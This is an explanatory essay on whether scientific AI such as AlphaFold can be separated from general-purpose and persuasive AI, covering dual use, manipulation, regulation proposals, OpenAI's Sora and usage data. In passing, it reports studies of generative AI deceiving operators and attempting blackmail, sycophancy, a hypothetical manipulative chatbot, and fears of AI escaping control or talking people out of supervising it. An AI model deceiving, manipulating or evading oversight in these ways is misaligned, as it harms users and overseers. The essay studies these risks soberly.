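# AI for science and AI for persuasion: dual use, manipulation and the case for regulating them differently

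## What is being compared: scientific and persuasive uses of AI

People tend to judge two uses of artificial intelligence (AI) very differently. Scientists use it to predict the shapes of proteins and to look for drugs. Other people, and sometimes the same people, use it to write, draw and converse in ways that change what somebody else believes or does. These uses overlap, though in public debate people often treat them as two separate technologies, one to encourage and one to restrain. Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same words to compare different things.

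A well-known version of the contrast comes from Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure prediction model AlphaFold. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). In the summer of 2025 he told the Guardian that he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it on problems such as cancer (Crouse, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, 2025). In April 2026 the interviewer Cleo Abram quoted the remark back to him, including the phrase "done more things like AlphaFold", and asked what had been gained and lost by the change of course (*The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*).

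Hassabis answered that he would have preferred scientists to build general AI slowly and together, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN, even if that took a decade or two longer. In the meantime, narrow systems like AlphaFold would have supplied cures and new materials. But language turned out to be easier for machines than he and his colleagues had expected, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a commercial race began. He did see benefits in this: ordinary people now use models only three to six months behind the ones in the labs, society gets used to the technology gradually, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss.

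Hassabis was talking about an order of development, with narrow systems first and general ones later, not about persuasion. When Abram asked which worries deserve more attention, Hassabis put deepfakes and misinformation well below the harmful use of AI by bad actors and the escape of AI systems from human control. The contrast between invisible scientific tools and the chatbot or image generator came from Abram's introduction. The popular contrast goes further and is about uses of AI, whereas Hassabis was mostly making a claim about models. It holds that AI that folds proteins yields knowledge and cures, that AI that talks yields persuasion and falsehood, and that society should want more of the first and less of the second.

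### General-purpose and specialised models

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many unrelated tasks. Gemini, Google's main family of such models, takes requests in ordinary language, often with an image or a recording attached, and produces text, computer code or pictures. The same model can summarise a contract, plan a holiday and draft a campaign speech. This range of abilities came from training on a very large and mixed body of data, and its developers did not build it for any of those tasks in particular.

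A specialised scientific model learns from scientific data and does a narrow range of tasks. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. That shape partly determines what the protein does in the body and where a drug could attach to it. AlphaFold cannot answer a question in English. It is also a biological AI model, a term for models that learn from biological data, including DNA.

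In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) classify the newer AlphaFold 3 and the DNA model Evo 2 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind. Researchers can do this, but all of those tasks belong to molecular biology, and the models can't produce a speech or a fake photograph. It therefore makes more sense to call them specialised when asking whether society can have scientific AI without conversational AI. The distinction is also less clear in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe how general-purpose systems can now operate specialised biological tools on a user's behalf, so that someone with little training can run the tools by typing requests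 in plain language.

### Dual use

Knowledge or a capability is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from arms control. Machine tools, chemicals and electronics with ordinary civilian uses can also go into weapons, so governments that wanted to restrict weapons without stopping trade listed such goods and required a licence to export them. Some forty governments coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry. AI regulation involves the same choice between controlling a capability, as export lists do with goods, and controlling what people do with it, as the convention does with chemicals.

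In the life sciences, the danger often comes from knowledge. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice reported that they had instead made one that killed mice, including vaccinated ones. The method was public, and a laboratory that intended harm might have tried something similar with a human virus. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that scientists review such experiments for possible misuse before starting them, and "dual use" became the usual name for the problem in biology.

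An AI model is partly like a machine tool and partly like a published method. A company can keep the model file locked up, but once the company publishes it, nobody can recall it. Scientific uses of AI are therefore not safe merely because they are scientific. Bengio and colleagues cite a tool designed to make molecules less toxic, which trivial changes turned into a tool for making them more toxic.

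Persuasion is also dual use, though people seldom call it that. The skill of talking someone out of a conspiracy theory is presumably close to the skill of talking someone into one, but researchers do not yet know whether AI systems are as good at persuading people of false claims as of true ones.

### Persuasion, manipulation, misinformation and deception

These four words overlap, but one example helps distinguish them. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a one-year-old should get the measles vaccine.

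Persuasion is any attempt to use communication to change what a person believes or does. The chatbot's reply is persuasion if it gives the known risks of measles and of the vaccine, answers the parent's follow-up questions and recommends the injection. Bengio and colleagues call this kind rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument and leaves the parent with a belief they can endorse as their own.

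Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, for instance by deceit or pressure. Suppose the parent has told the chatbot that an older child once nearly died of pneumonia. The chatbot now brings up that night each time the parent hesitates, and adds that a decent parent would have booked the appointment already. This is manipulation, even though every factual statement in the conversation may be true and the vaccine may well be the right choice. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that influence for good ends, such as healthier behaviour, is still ethically problematic if it bypasses the person's reasoning or consent. It is harder to settle where pressure begins. Many people would consider it fair to tell a true story about a sick child once, but some would consider it unfair, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers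 also disagree about where to draw the line.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent. A chatbot might tell a parent that the measles vaccine causes autism because that false claim appears in its training text. This is misinformation even though nobody meant to mislead the parent. If an anti-vaccine group had set up the chatbot to repeat it, the same claim would be disinformation, which is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose.

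Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. These can be beliefs about the chatbot itself, so a chatbot whose medical facts are all accurate still deceives the parent if it presents itself as a nurse or conceals that a vaccine manufacturer pays for it. A fact-checker who read these conversations sentence by sentence would therefore catch the autism claim but could easily pass the one about the night with pneumonia.

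People developed terms like manipulation to describe one another's behaviour, and Klenk asks how to judge influence when no human intention accounts for it. For example, a chatbot might agree with whatever the hesitant parent seems to want to hear because human raters preferred agreeable answers during training, which developers call sycophancy. If the child stays unvaccinated as a result, no one planned it. The definition of deception that Bengio and colleagues give avoids part of this problem because it covers only a system's observable outputs and their effects, and leaves open whether the system has mental states. It seems sensible to judge manipulation in the same way, by how a message works on the person who receives it.

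### What a model is and what people use it for

The popular contrast between AI for science and AI for persuasion conflates the type of model, which may be general-purpose or specialised, with what the model is used for. Either type can be used for either purpose, so there are four combinations.

| | People use it for science | People use it for persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose model** | Gemini inside AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms | GPT-4 in conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories |
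| **Specialised model** | AlphaFold predicting a protein's shape | An advertising model predicting which advert a given person will click |

People who contrast AlphaFold with the chatbot are comparing the bottom left of this table with the top right and leaving out the other cells. A single model can fill the whole top row. A company cannot release Gemini's scientific abilities while holding back its persuasive ones, so a restriction on the model affects both uses.

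People often forget the bottom-right cell, which covers specialised systems for persuasion. Advertising models belong here. They use what a platform has recorded about a person to estimate the probability that the person will click on each of a set of possible adverts, but they don't write anything. They are as narrow as AlphaFold and were used for persuasion long before ChatGPT. Specialised systems that produce arguments are rarer. One example is IBM's Project Debater, which the company demonstrated in 2018 and 2019 and which only argued one side of a debating motion. Researchers who want an especially persuasive system today tend to start with a general-purpose model and train it further on whether its listeners were convinced. Bengio and colleagues report that this training does make the model more persuasive.

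The table also doesn't separate good uses from bad ones. Most people would welcome the persuasion in the conspiracy-theory conversations, and the toxicity tool was a scientific use that went wrong.

### Four senses of "dominate"

People who debate whether AI matters more for science or for persuasion often say that one use dominates the other. They can mean at least four things by this, and the evidence for each is different.

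Someone comparing the two uses may mean their shares of all requests or working hours. The natural evidence is AI companies' usage records, but a request for help with an email does not show whether the email will inform, persuade or cheat its reader. Much scientific use also never appears in a chatbot's records. Hassabis told Abram that DeepMind first considered a service to which biologists would send one protein at a time. During the meeting, he worked out that the company could instead predict the structure of every known protein, about 200 million of them, within a year, and put the results in a free database. A biologist who looks up a structure today is using the output of a calculation run long ago, and counting requests misses most of that calculation's value.

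User counts are a poor way to compare the reach of scientific and persuasive AI. Over 3 million researchers use AlphaFold, according to Fortune (2026), while Gemini has over 950 million users a month, roughly three hundred times as many, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). But Gemini's users are only people whom a chatbot could persuade, and most of what they ask it may have nothing to do with their opinions. AlphaFold will reach most people only indirectly, if at all, through a drug that a researcher developed with its help. User counts therefore do little more than set an upper limit on direct influence. For persuasion, the number of people who saw a given message is better evidence, and distributing a message often costs more than producing it.

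Experiments measure the size of the effect per person. Persuasion research usually reports it in percentage points, meaning the difference between two percentages or one step on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. In the conspiracy-theory experiment, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, 2,190 people took part, and three rounds of conversation with the AI lowered belief by 16.5 points, an effect that persisted two months later. Clinical trials in medicine measure survival or symptoms instead, and there is no common unit for comparing these with changes in belief. Within persuasion, the total shift in opinion is the effect per person multiplied by the number of people reached. A message that moves a hundred million people by one point shifts as much opinion in total as one that moves ten million people by ten. A message with a weak effect in the laboratory can therefore matter more than one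 with a strong effect if it reaches many more people.

The two uses can also be compared by their worst possible outcomes, which is roughly what Hassabis was doing when he called misinformation a small issue beside the others. For science, the usual fear is a biological weapon. Averages don't capture this risk, because one success among a billion harmless requests would be enough for disaster. Researchers can't test it directly either, since the experiment might itself break the law or a weapons treaty, so they measure how much AI helps people with similar but harmless laboratory work. For persuasion, the fears are vaguer: that the public will no longer trust any source of information, or that an AI system will talk people out of supervising it. The same products can also serve both uses. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released general-purpose models with extra safeguards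 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

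## Arguments for and against separating scientific AI from general-purpose AI

Some people think society could keep most of the scientific benefits of AI while holding back the general-purpose models that also persuade. Others think this is impossible, either because science and persuasion draw on the same abilities or because popular products pay for the research. All of these arguments combine testable claims with judgements about which risks are worth taking.

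### Tool AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He proposes building tool AI, which stays narrow or depends on human direction, but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be smarter than people at virtually every task. He compared this with biotechnology, where the law can ban human cloning without depriving anyone of vaccines. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reports that when he asked the audience at a Lisbon conference in November 2024 who wanted AI to help cure diseases, many raised their hands, but he saw none when he asked who wanted AI that would replace humanity.

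The more detailed version comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the same institute. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, splits AGI into three properties that match its initials: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but has neither of the other properties. A small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is highly capable within one game. The argument runs roughly as follows:

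- **Premise 1:** AI escapes human control when a single system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans.
- **Premise 2:** People can probably keep control of systems that lack at least one of these properties, although a system with two of them needs a lot of management.
- **Premise 3:** Such systems can supply almost everything people want from AI, including faster medical research.
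- **Premise 4:** Governments can prevent the full combination, because the largest AI systems run on specialised chips from a handful of companies.
- **Conclusion:** Governments should block AGI, and companies should build tools.

Aguirre would have governments track and cap the computation that goes into AI. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits. When a tool does act on its own, he wants a guarantee consisting of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

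Tegmark described one way to get such a guarantee. People specify what a tool must do, and a powerful but untrusted AI writes the program along with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. This could work for properties that someone can state formally, such as having an off switch, but it's hard to see how it would work for manipulation, which nobody has formally defined. The method also requires an AI powerful enough to write the tools, and that AI may be close to what Tegmark wants to forbid.

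Aguirre also draws his line in a different place from the popular one between science and persuasion. He accepts that a capable chatbot that answers questions and takes no actions can count as tool AI, because it lacks autonomy. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on what to build instead, he names personalised persuasion, attention capture and manipulation as a significant threat that would remain after a ban on AGI. He expects feeds of AI-made content tailored to a single person, and assistants that steer customers on behalf of the companies providing them. His remedies are separate from the ban and include privacy rules, laws against AI systems impersonating people, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. The ban itself would therefore do little for someone who mainly worries about propaganda.

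There is also the practical difficulty that a capable general model that waits for instructions becomes an agent as soon as somebody writes a program that feeds its output back to it and lets it run commands. Companies have good commercial reasons to do this. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) treats OpenAI's hiring of the creator of OpenClaw, an agent program, as a sign that the company is turning to agents. A government that permitted powerful passive models would have to control what customers built around them.

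Researchers can test whether tools supply most of the benefits by looking at which kinds of model have produced discoveries. They can test the claim about losing control only in part, because they can study misbehavior in today's agents but cannot yet experiment on AI that outperforms people at everything. Aguirre also concedes that cures would come later without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He argues that almost everyone will still benefit if humanity waits until AGI is safe, whereas a mistake made in haste might be permanent. But people who die in the meantime would not benefit, and no experiment can settle how much their lives should count against a risk to everybody.

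### Predictability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, worries more that AI is unreliable than that it is too intelligent. In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, a passage from the New York Times, Marcus (2025) observed that the industry cannot guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions. Studies had documented such systems deceiving their operators and attempting blackmail. He wrote that AlphaFold and Waymo's self-driving software would not do this because they operate within much narrower limits. He argued that developers should stop using general-purpose models for everything because a narrow system can fail only in narrow ways, nobody knows how to impose similar limits on a general-purpose model, and people should not use an unpredictable system where a predictable one would do.

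In September 2026, Marcus went further in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, calling for a public boycott and a pause in building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust. He doesn't want the pause to become a permanent ban. He fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, and wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or worsens, though he doesn't expect human extinction. The following month, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* listed harms already under way, including deepfake pornography, phishing and governments' subtle influence on language models.

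Marcus's boycott essay instead contrasts language models with "classical, deterministic AI", which always gives the same output for the same input. His examples are search engines, recommendation engines and route planners, none of which has broken into a website without being instructed to.

The case for separating scientific AI from general-purpose AI is stronger when it rests on narrowness than on determinism. AlphaFold 3 is narrow but not deterministic. It starts from a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step, much as an image generator refines random noise into a picture, so separate runs can give different structures. A language model can be made almost deterministic by always choosing the most probable next word, but it would then repeat any false answer each time it was asked the same question. AlphaFold cannot attempt blackmail because it can only produce molecular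 structures.

Even so, narrowness limits what a system does unexpectedly, but not what its owner deliberately does with it. A recommendation engine won't escape from a test environment, but its operator can tune it to keep people scrolling, and if angry posts do that best, people will see more of them. Aguirre counts addictive feed algorithms among the dangers of tool AI. Marcus includes recommendation engines in his list of safe technologies, although they are one of the main instruments of online persuasion. His classification makes sense if the worry is accidents, but much less if the worry is manipulation. Users can also misuse specialised biological models, however predictable those models are.

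Researchers can easily check Marcus's claim about reliability where a specialised and a general-purpose system can do the same job, by giving both the same tasks and counting errors and failures to follow instructions. The comparison is harder where no specialised system exists, as with most writing, where the practical alternative to a language model is usually a person.

### Shared abilities

The main argument against separation concerns general-purpose models:

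- **Premise 1:** A scientist who uses a language model relies on its ability to recall facts, reason about them and explain them to a particular reader.
- **Premise 2:** A propagandist relies on the same abilities.
- **Premise 3:** The request itself often doesn't reveal the purpose.
- **Conclusion:** A developer can't offer the scientific use without the persuasive one, or block the persuasive use without damaging the scientific one.

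In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an attacker who wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password. The attacker has to scan social media profiles, choose a target, write a personalised email and use the stolen password. Individually, these tasks need not look malicious. The harm comes from how the attacker's own program combines them, and the model has no information about that. A model asked for a persuasive email therefore cannot tell whether it is for marketing or phishing.

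A public health researcher might ask why parents in a certain town distrust the measles vaccine and what message would change their minds. An anti-vaccine group would want the same analysis in order to write the opposite message. This overlap weakens Tegmark's comparison with biotechnology. A factory can make vaccines without taking any of the steps involved in cloning a person, so an inspector can allow one and forbid the other. But a general-purpose model acquires its scientific and persuasive abilities in the same training.

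All this is compatible with building more systems like AlphaFold, because they can't write prose. Even in general-purpose models, scientific and persuasive skills probably overlap only partly. Some persuasive skill comes from the extra training on listeners' reactions that Bengio and colleagues describe, which a company can leave out. Persuasion is also easier with access to the reader's personal history, a feed the reader checks every day, or many fake accounts, and a company could sell a laboratory assistant without any of these.

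A fairly direct experiment would test how closely persuasive and scientific abilities are linked. Developers could train a model to be less persuasive and then measure how far its performance on scientific tasks fell. A large drop would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while a small one would suggest that a company could hold back some persuasive ability.

### Defences downstream of the model

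Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a model lacks the context to recognise misuse, the main defences should be downstream, where an attacker uses the output. Against phishing, this means email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. These defences were developed against human attackers and work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Against biological weapons, it means checks on people who order synthetic DNA or dangerous materials. They still see some value in training models to refuse harmful requests, mainly because refusals hinder casual attackers. But strict refusals also deprive defenders of useful tools, while determined attackers can train their own models.

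Narayanan and Kapoor defended this position in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The writer Derek Thompson had argued that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers fail to foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such limits would delay the spread of these abilities very little. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no comparably scarce material, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly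 defended, and that the US government has done little about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for downstream defences is convincing for phishing but less so for persuasion in general. A phishing email has to pass through a filter, and it usually contains something the filter can recognise, such as a link to a fake login page. A misleading political post passes through a social media platform, and platforms have a poor record. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that market forces arguably failed to align the platforms' interests with society's, that regulators were slow, and that research on the harms remains contested. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the company that runs the model also delivers the message, so the only remaining check is the user's own judgement.

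Downstream defence suits campaigns that need a platform to reach an audience. In one-to-one conversations, responsibility falls on the AI provider, which may be able to see the whole exchange even if the model can't predict how the user will use it. Platforms and AI companies could test this division of responsibility by recording how much harmful content each defence stops and how much legitimate use it blocks.

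### Health and the wider economy

Some people who favour automating most work reject Aguirre's premise that tools could supply nearly all the benefits of AI. They point out that a medical discovery helps nobody until other people have tested, manufactured and delivered it, and that these steps depend on industries outside medicine. For example, no increase in medical research spending in 1925 could have produced an MRI scanner, because most hospital scanners need a powerful magnet cooled by liquid helium, and all of them need a computer to turn signals into images. A better protein model speeds up one step out of many, whereas general digital workers (AI agents that can do most jobs people do at a computer) could speed up nearly all of them. On this view, such agents will do far more for human health than tools like AlphaFold, and restricting them will cause avoidable deaths.

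Suppose, as a made-up example, that a drug takes twelve years to reach patients. Finding and designing the molecule takes two years, planning, paperwork and manufacturing take six, and seeing whether patients get better takes four. A perfect design tool would save two years. Digital workers that halved the time for planning, paperwork and manufacturing would save three. Neither would shorten the four years of watching patients, which depend on how fast the disease progresses.

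People who make the shared-capability argument often extend it from AI that writes to agents that act. They say that an agent able to do any job can also do a harmful one, and that removing the danger would remove much of the agent's value.

Scientists rarely have to choose between a protein tool and an AI that can do every job, because people already do the planning and paperwork, and developers can build narrow tools for many of those tasks too. General agents may also depend on specialised models for the scientific step. In a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* that also covered materials and chemistry, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, said that the models that work well for proteins "are really specialized", although he mentioned the hope of more generic ones later (LeCun, 2026). An agent in a drug company would probably run a protein model much as a chemist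 does now.

The argument also covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. If it's right, it justifies using agents in hospitals, factories and regulators' offices, but it gives no reason to build a chatbot that flatters its users or an endless feed of generated video. Economists can measure which steps delay new drugs and whether companies that use agents get through them faster. But the claim about the total effect on health over several decades is a forecast that nobody can check in time to decide what to build.

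### Do consumer products pay for science?

The remaining argument against separation is about money:

- **Premise 1:** AI that can do scientific research needs enormous amounts of capital and computing power.
- **Premise 2:** Consumer products earn more than they cost, or attract investors who cover the difference.
- **Premise 3:** Companies spend much of that money on research that leads to scientific AI.
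- **Premise 4:** Nobody else would pay on the same scale.
- **Conclusion:** Consumer products speed up science, even when they look frivolous.

One argument against separation is that only consumer products can pay for scientific AI. AlphaFold offers some support for this, because DeepMind developed it as part of Google's parent company, which made most of its money from advertising. Specialised persuasion systems therefore helped to pay for the best-known scientific model. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories, many of them publicly funded, had determined over half a century, and David Baker, who shared the Nobel Prize with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, built rival protein models at a university. The argument therefore looks wrong for specialised models, though it is more plausible for the largest general-purpose ones, which cost far more to train.

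OpenAI's Sora app, released on 30 September 2025, provides a recent test. It showed users a TikTok-style feed of short AI-generated videos and let them put themselves and their friends into the clips. In the launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledged concerns about addictive feeds and promised to ask users periodically about their wellbeing (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to close the app if it did not improve users' lives (The Decoder, *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app if users' lives don't improve*).

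The app was immediately popular but also drew criticism. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* found that the most-liked reply to OpenAI's announcement on X was "Finally, pure slop" ("slop" is a common word for low-value AI content). Another user contrasted Altman's recent appeals for money to cure cancer with the launch of "AI slop videos". Altman replied that OpenAI mostly needed the capital to build "AI that can do science", and that almost all of its research effort went into AGI. He added that it was nice to make people smile along the way and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". This is a cautious version of the funding argument, because Altman only hoped that Sora would contribute some of the money.

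*OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* (Zeff, 2025) describes current and former staff, including researchers, who seemed torn over how OpenAI's social media app fitted its mission of benefiting humanity. One of them, John Hallman, wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary". Three former employees told NPR (2025) that the launch did not surprise them, at a time when investors were pressing for another success like ChatGPT.

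Less than six months later, on 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen by 45 per cent. OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus. Sora used a lot of computing power, which every leading AI company was short of, and Anthropic and Google were competing hard for business customers. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for AI videos, but the deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

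Reports of Sora's cost differ widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* relays a Wall Street Journal finding that the app cost about $1 million a day and that its users fell from about a million to about 500,000. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of $15 million a day and quotes an executive who called the economics "completely unsustainable". Even at the lower figure, half a million users would cost about $2 each per day, or $60 a month, three times the $20 OpenAI charged for its standard ChatGPT subscription. Sora is very unlikely to have had any surplus to spend on science.

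Sora may have held research back. In Inc.'s *OpenAI Just Killed Sora and It's All Anthropic's Fault*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes taking computing power away from research teams so that ChatGPT users could generate images, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". Employees had complained that Sora, too, was a drag on the company's computing resources. When a company can't get enough chips, a successful consumer product competes with research for them, a problem the funding argument misses because it treats money as the scarce resource. Marcus makes a broader complaint in *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, saying that language models leave no room for other kinds of AI.

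When OpenAI closed Sora, it moved the computing power to coding, business products and agents rather than to science. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that on 17 April the head of Sora and the head of OpenAI for Science, the company's group for scientific work, both announced that they were leaving. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* described both Sora and the science group as "side quests" that the company was shutting down. But OpenAI told Quartz (2026) that the science work was moving into the teams that build its models, products and infrastructure, and that Prism, its research tool for scientists, would join the team behind Codex, its coding product. Either description could be fair, because a company might close a separate science department if it expected its main models to do science or if it had lost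 interest in science.

The episode counts against the idea that any popular consumer product helps to pay for research. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT, which is also a consumer product but a far larger business. The Next Web put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion and its projected losses at $14 billion, so investors were funding a large part of its spending, and some of them may have invested because ChatGPT was popular. One company's experience also cannot show whether governments would have paid for the same research. To test the funding argument properly, economists would need accounts that separate revenue by product and computing power by purpose.

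Sora's critics can't claim much credit for its closure, because the reported reasons were cost, computing power and competition. The critics had objected to deepfakes and slop, and AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after protests from families and an actors' union. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI, complained in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that things seem to change for business reasons and not because of harm.

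In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry that researchers who see AI only as a destructive force will give up on influencing it. They ask scientists to press for a more ethical industry, document harmful uses, use AI to benefit the communities they serve, and help universities and professional societies prepare for disruption. Their examples of good uses include protein-structure prediction and conversations in which language models answer people's doubts about climate change, so they are willing to promote persuasion when it spreads accurate information.

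Gregory's complaint suggests that such appeals have limited influence on a company that has to cover its costs. Scientists have more say over public research, and Schneier and Sanders also mention the AI models that national laboratories are building for science. Those models depend on continued government funding rather than revenue from a popular video app.

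## Usage records: what people use general-purpose models for

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publish statistics on what people ask their models to do. No other source gives a better idea of which uses are common. The usual baseline is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release called Signals, and Anthropic's equivalent is its Economic Index.

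### How a usage study works

For Signals, software draws 100,000 messages a month at random, removes names and other identifying details, and passes each one to a language model to classify. OpenAI's researchers don't read the messages. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that the model also receives up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message like "make it shorter" means little alone. The model then assigns one of 24 labels, such as translation or cooking, which OpenAI merges into a few broad topics. To check the model's labels, OpenAI compared them with human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

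OpenAI adds a small amount of random noise to the counts before publishing them, so that nobody can tell from the totals whether a particular message was in the sample. This technique, called differential privacy, has little effect on the figure for a topic that accounts for a quarter of all messages.

Signals covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. It leaves out business accounts and the coding product Codex, so OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the figures probably understate business and technical use. OpenAI also excludes users who give their age as under 18, users who have opted out of training on their messages, deleted conversations, and banned accounts.

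The 2025 study and Signals also sample differently. The study picked conversations at random and took a message from each, while Signals picks messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. A difference of a point or two between their results may therefore come from the sampling rather than from what users were doing.

### Advice, writing and information

In the 2025 study, practical guidance made up 28.3 per cent of messages, writing 28.1 per cent and seeking information 21.3 per cent, according to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Practical guidance means advice fitted to the user, such as a workout plan or help with homework. Tutoring alone accounted for about a tenth of all messages. Seeking information is similar to web search. In more than half of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text they already had. Computer programming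 made up only 4.2 per cent of messages.

An article in the Harvard Business Review, based on posts in online forums, named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues later found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages. People presumably post more often about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed their grammar. The same bias could affect impressions of how much people use AI for propaganda or research.

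OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49 per cent of messages asked for information or advice, 40 per cent asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 per cent did neither, as when the user was chatting or playing a game. About 70 per cent of use was unrelated to work.

A year later, the same three topics still led. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) describes multimedia as the fastest-growing use, at 7.8 per cent of messages worldwide and more than 10 per cent in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI had released a new image generator in April. The multimedia category includes the image generation that critics of AI often have in mind, as well as requests to describe a photograph to a blind user or make a spreadsheet of mortgage payments.

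Claude's users have been more technical. The Decoder reported that coding was the top use on Anthropic's chat site in February 2026, at 35 per cent. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent. These categories don't match OpenAI's, since an explanation could be about tax or quantum mechanics, but they also show a lot of ordinary advice and paperwork.

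### How much of it is science?

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that ChatGPT received nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics by the end of 2025, up from 5.7 million at the start of the year. About 1.3 million people a week were sending them in January 2026. A message counted as advanced if it was research-oriented and needed graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer well.

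To turn this into a share, one needs the total number of messages. Chatterji and colleagues give 18 billion a week from 700 million users in July 2025, which fits the figure of about 2.5 billion a day in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The calculation is then:

8.4 million ÷ 18,000 million ≈ 0.0005, or roughly 0.05 per cent

That is about one message in 2,100, but the two numbers come from different dates. If scientific use grew steadily through 2025, it would have been around 7 million messages a week in July, or nearer 0.04 per cent of the total. If ChatGPT as a whole kept growing after July, the January share would also be below 0.05 per cent. The total covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out the business and university accounts that many scientists use. The science count may or may not include those accounts. Neither number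 covers requests that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models through its programming interface, or any use of specialised models such as AlphaFold.

The definition of "advanced" matters more than any of this. The 1.3 million people sent 8.4 million advanced messages a week, or six or seven each. But OpenAI reports that these users send about 3.5 times as many messages as a typical user. If the typical user sends about 26 a week, as the July totals imply, that would be roughly 90. They average nine requests a week just for general overviews of a subject. Most of what researchers ask ChatGPT is therefore left out of the count, presumably including a good deal that helps their research.

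Anthropic defines scientific use more loosely than OpenAI and reports a share more than a hundred times as large. Its September 2025 report put scientific tasks at 7.2 per cent of Claude use, up from 6.3 per cent about eight months earlier. Anthropic matches conversations to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation, so a student's chemistry question can count alongside a chemist's. Claude's more technical users may explain some of the gap, but the difference in definition probably explains most of it. Academic writing is similarly mixed. In the June 2026 data, only 15 per cent of the conversations that produced an academic paper were at a reading level that Anthropic equates with a PhD, which suggests that students wrote many of the others.

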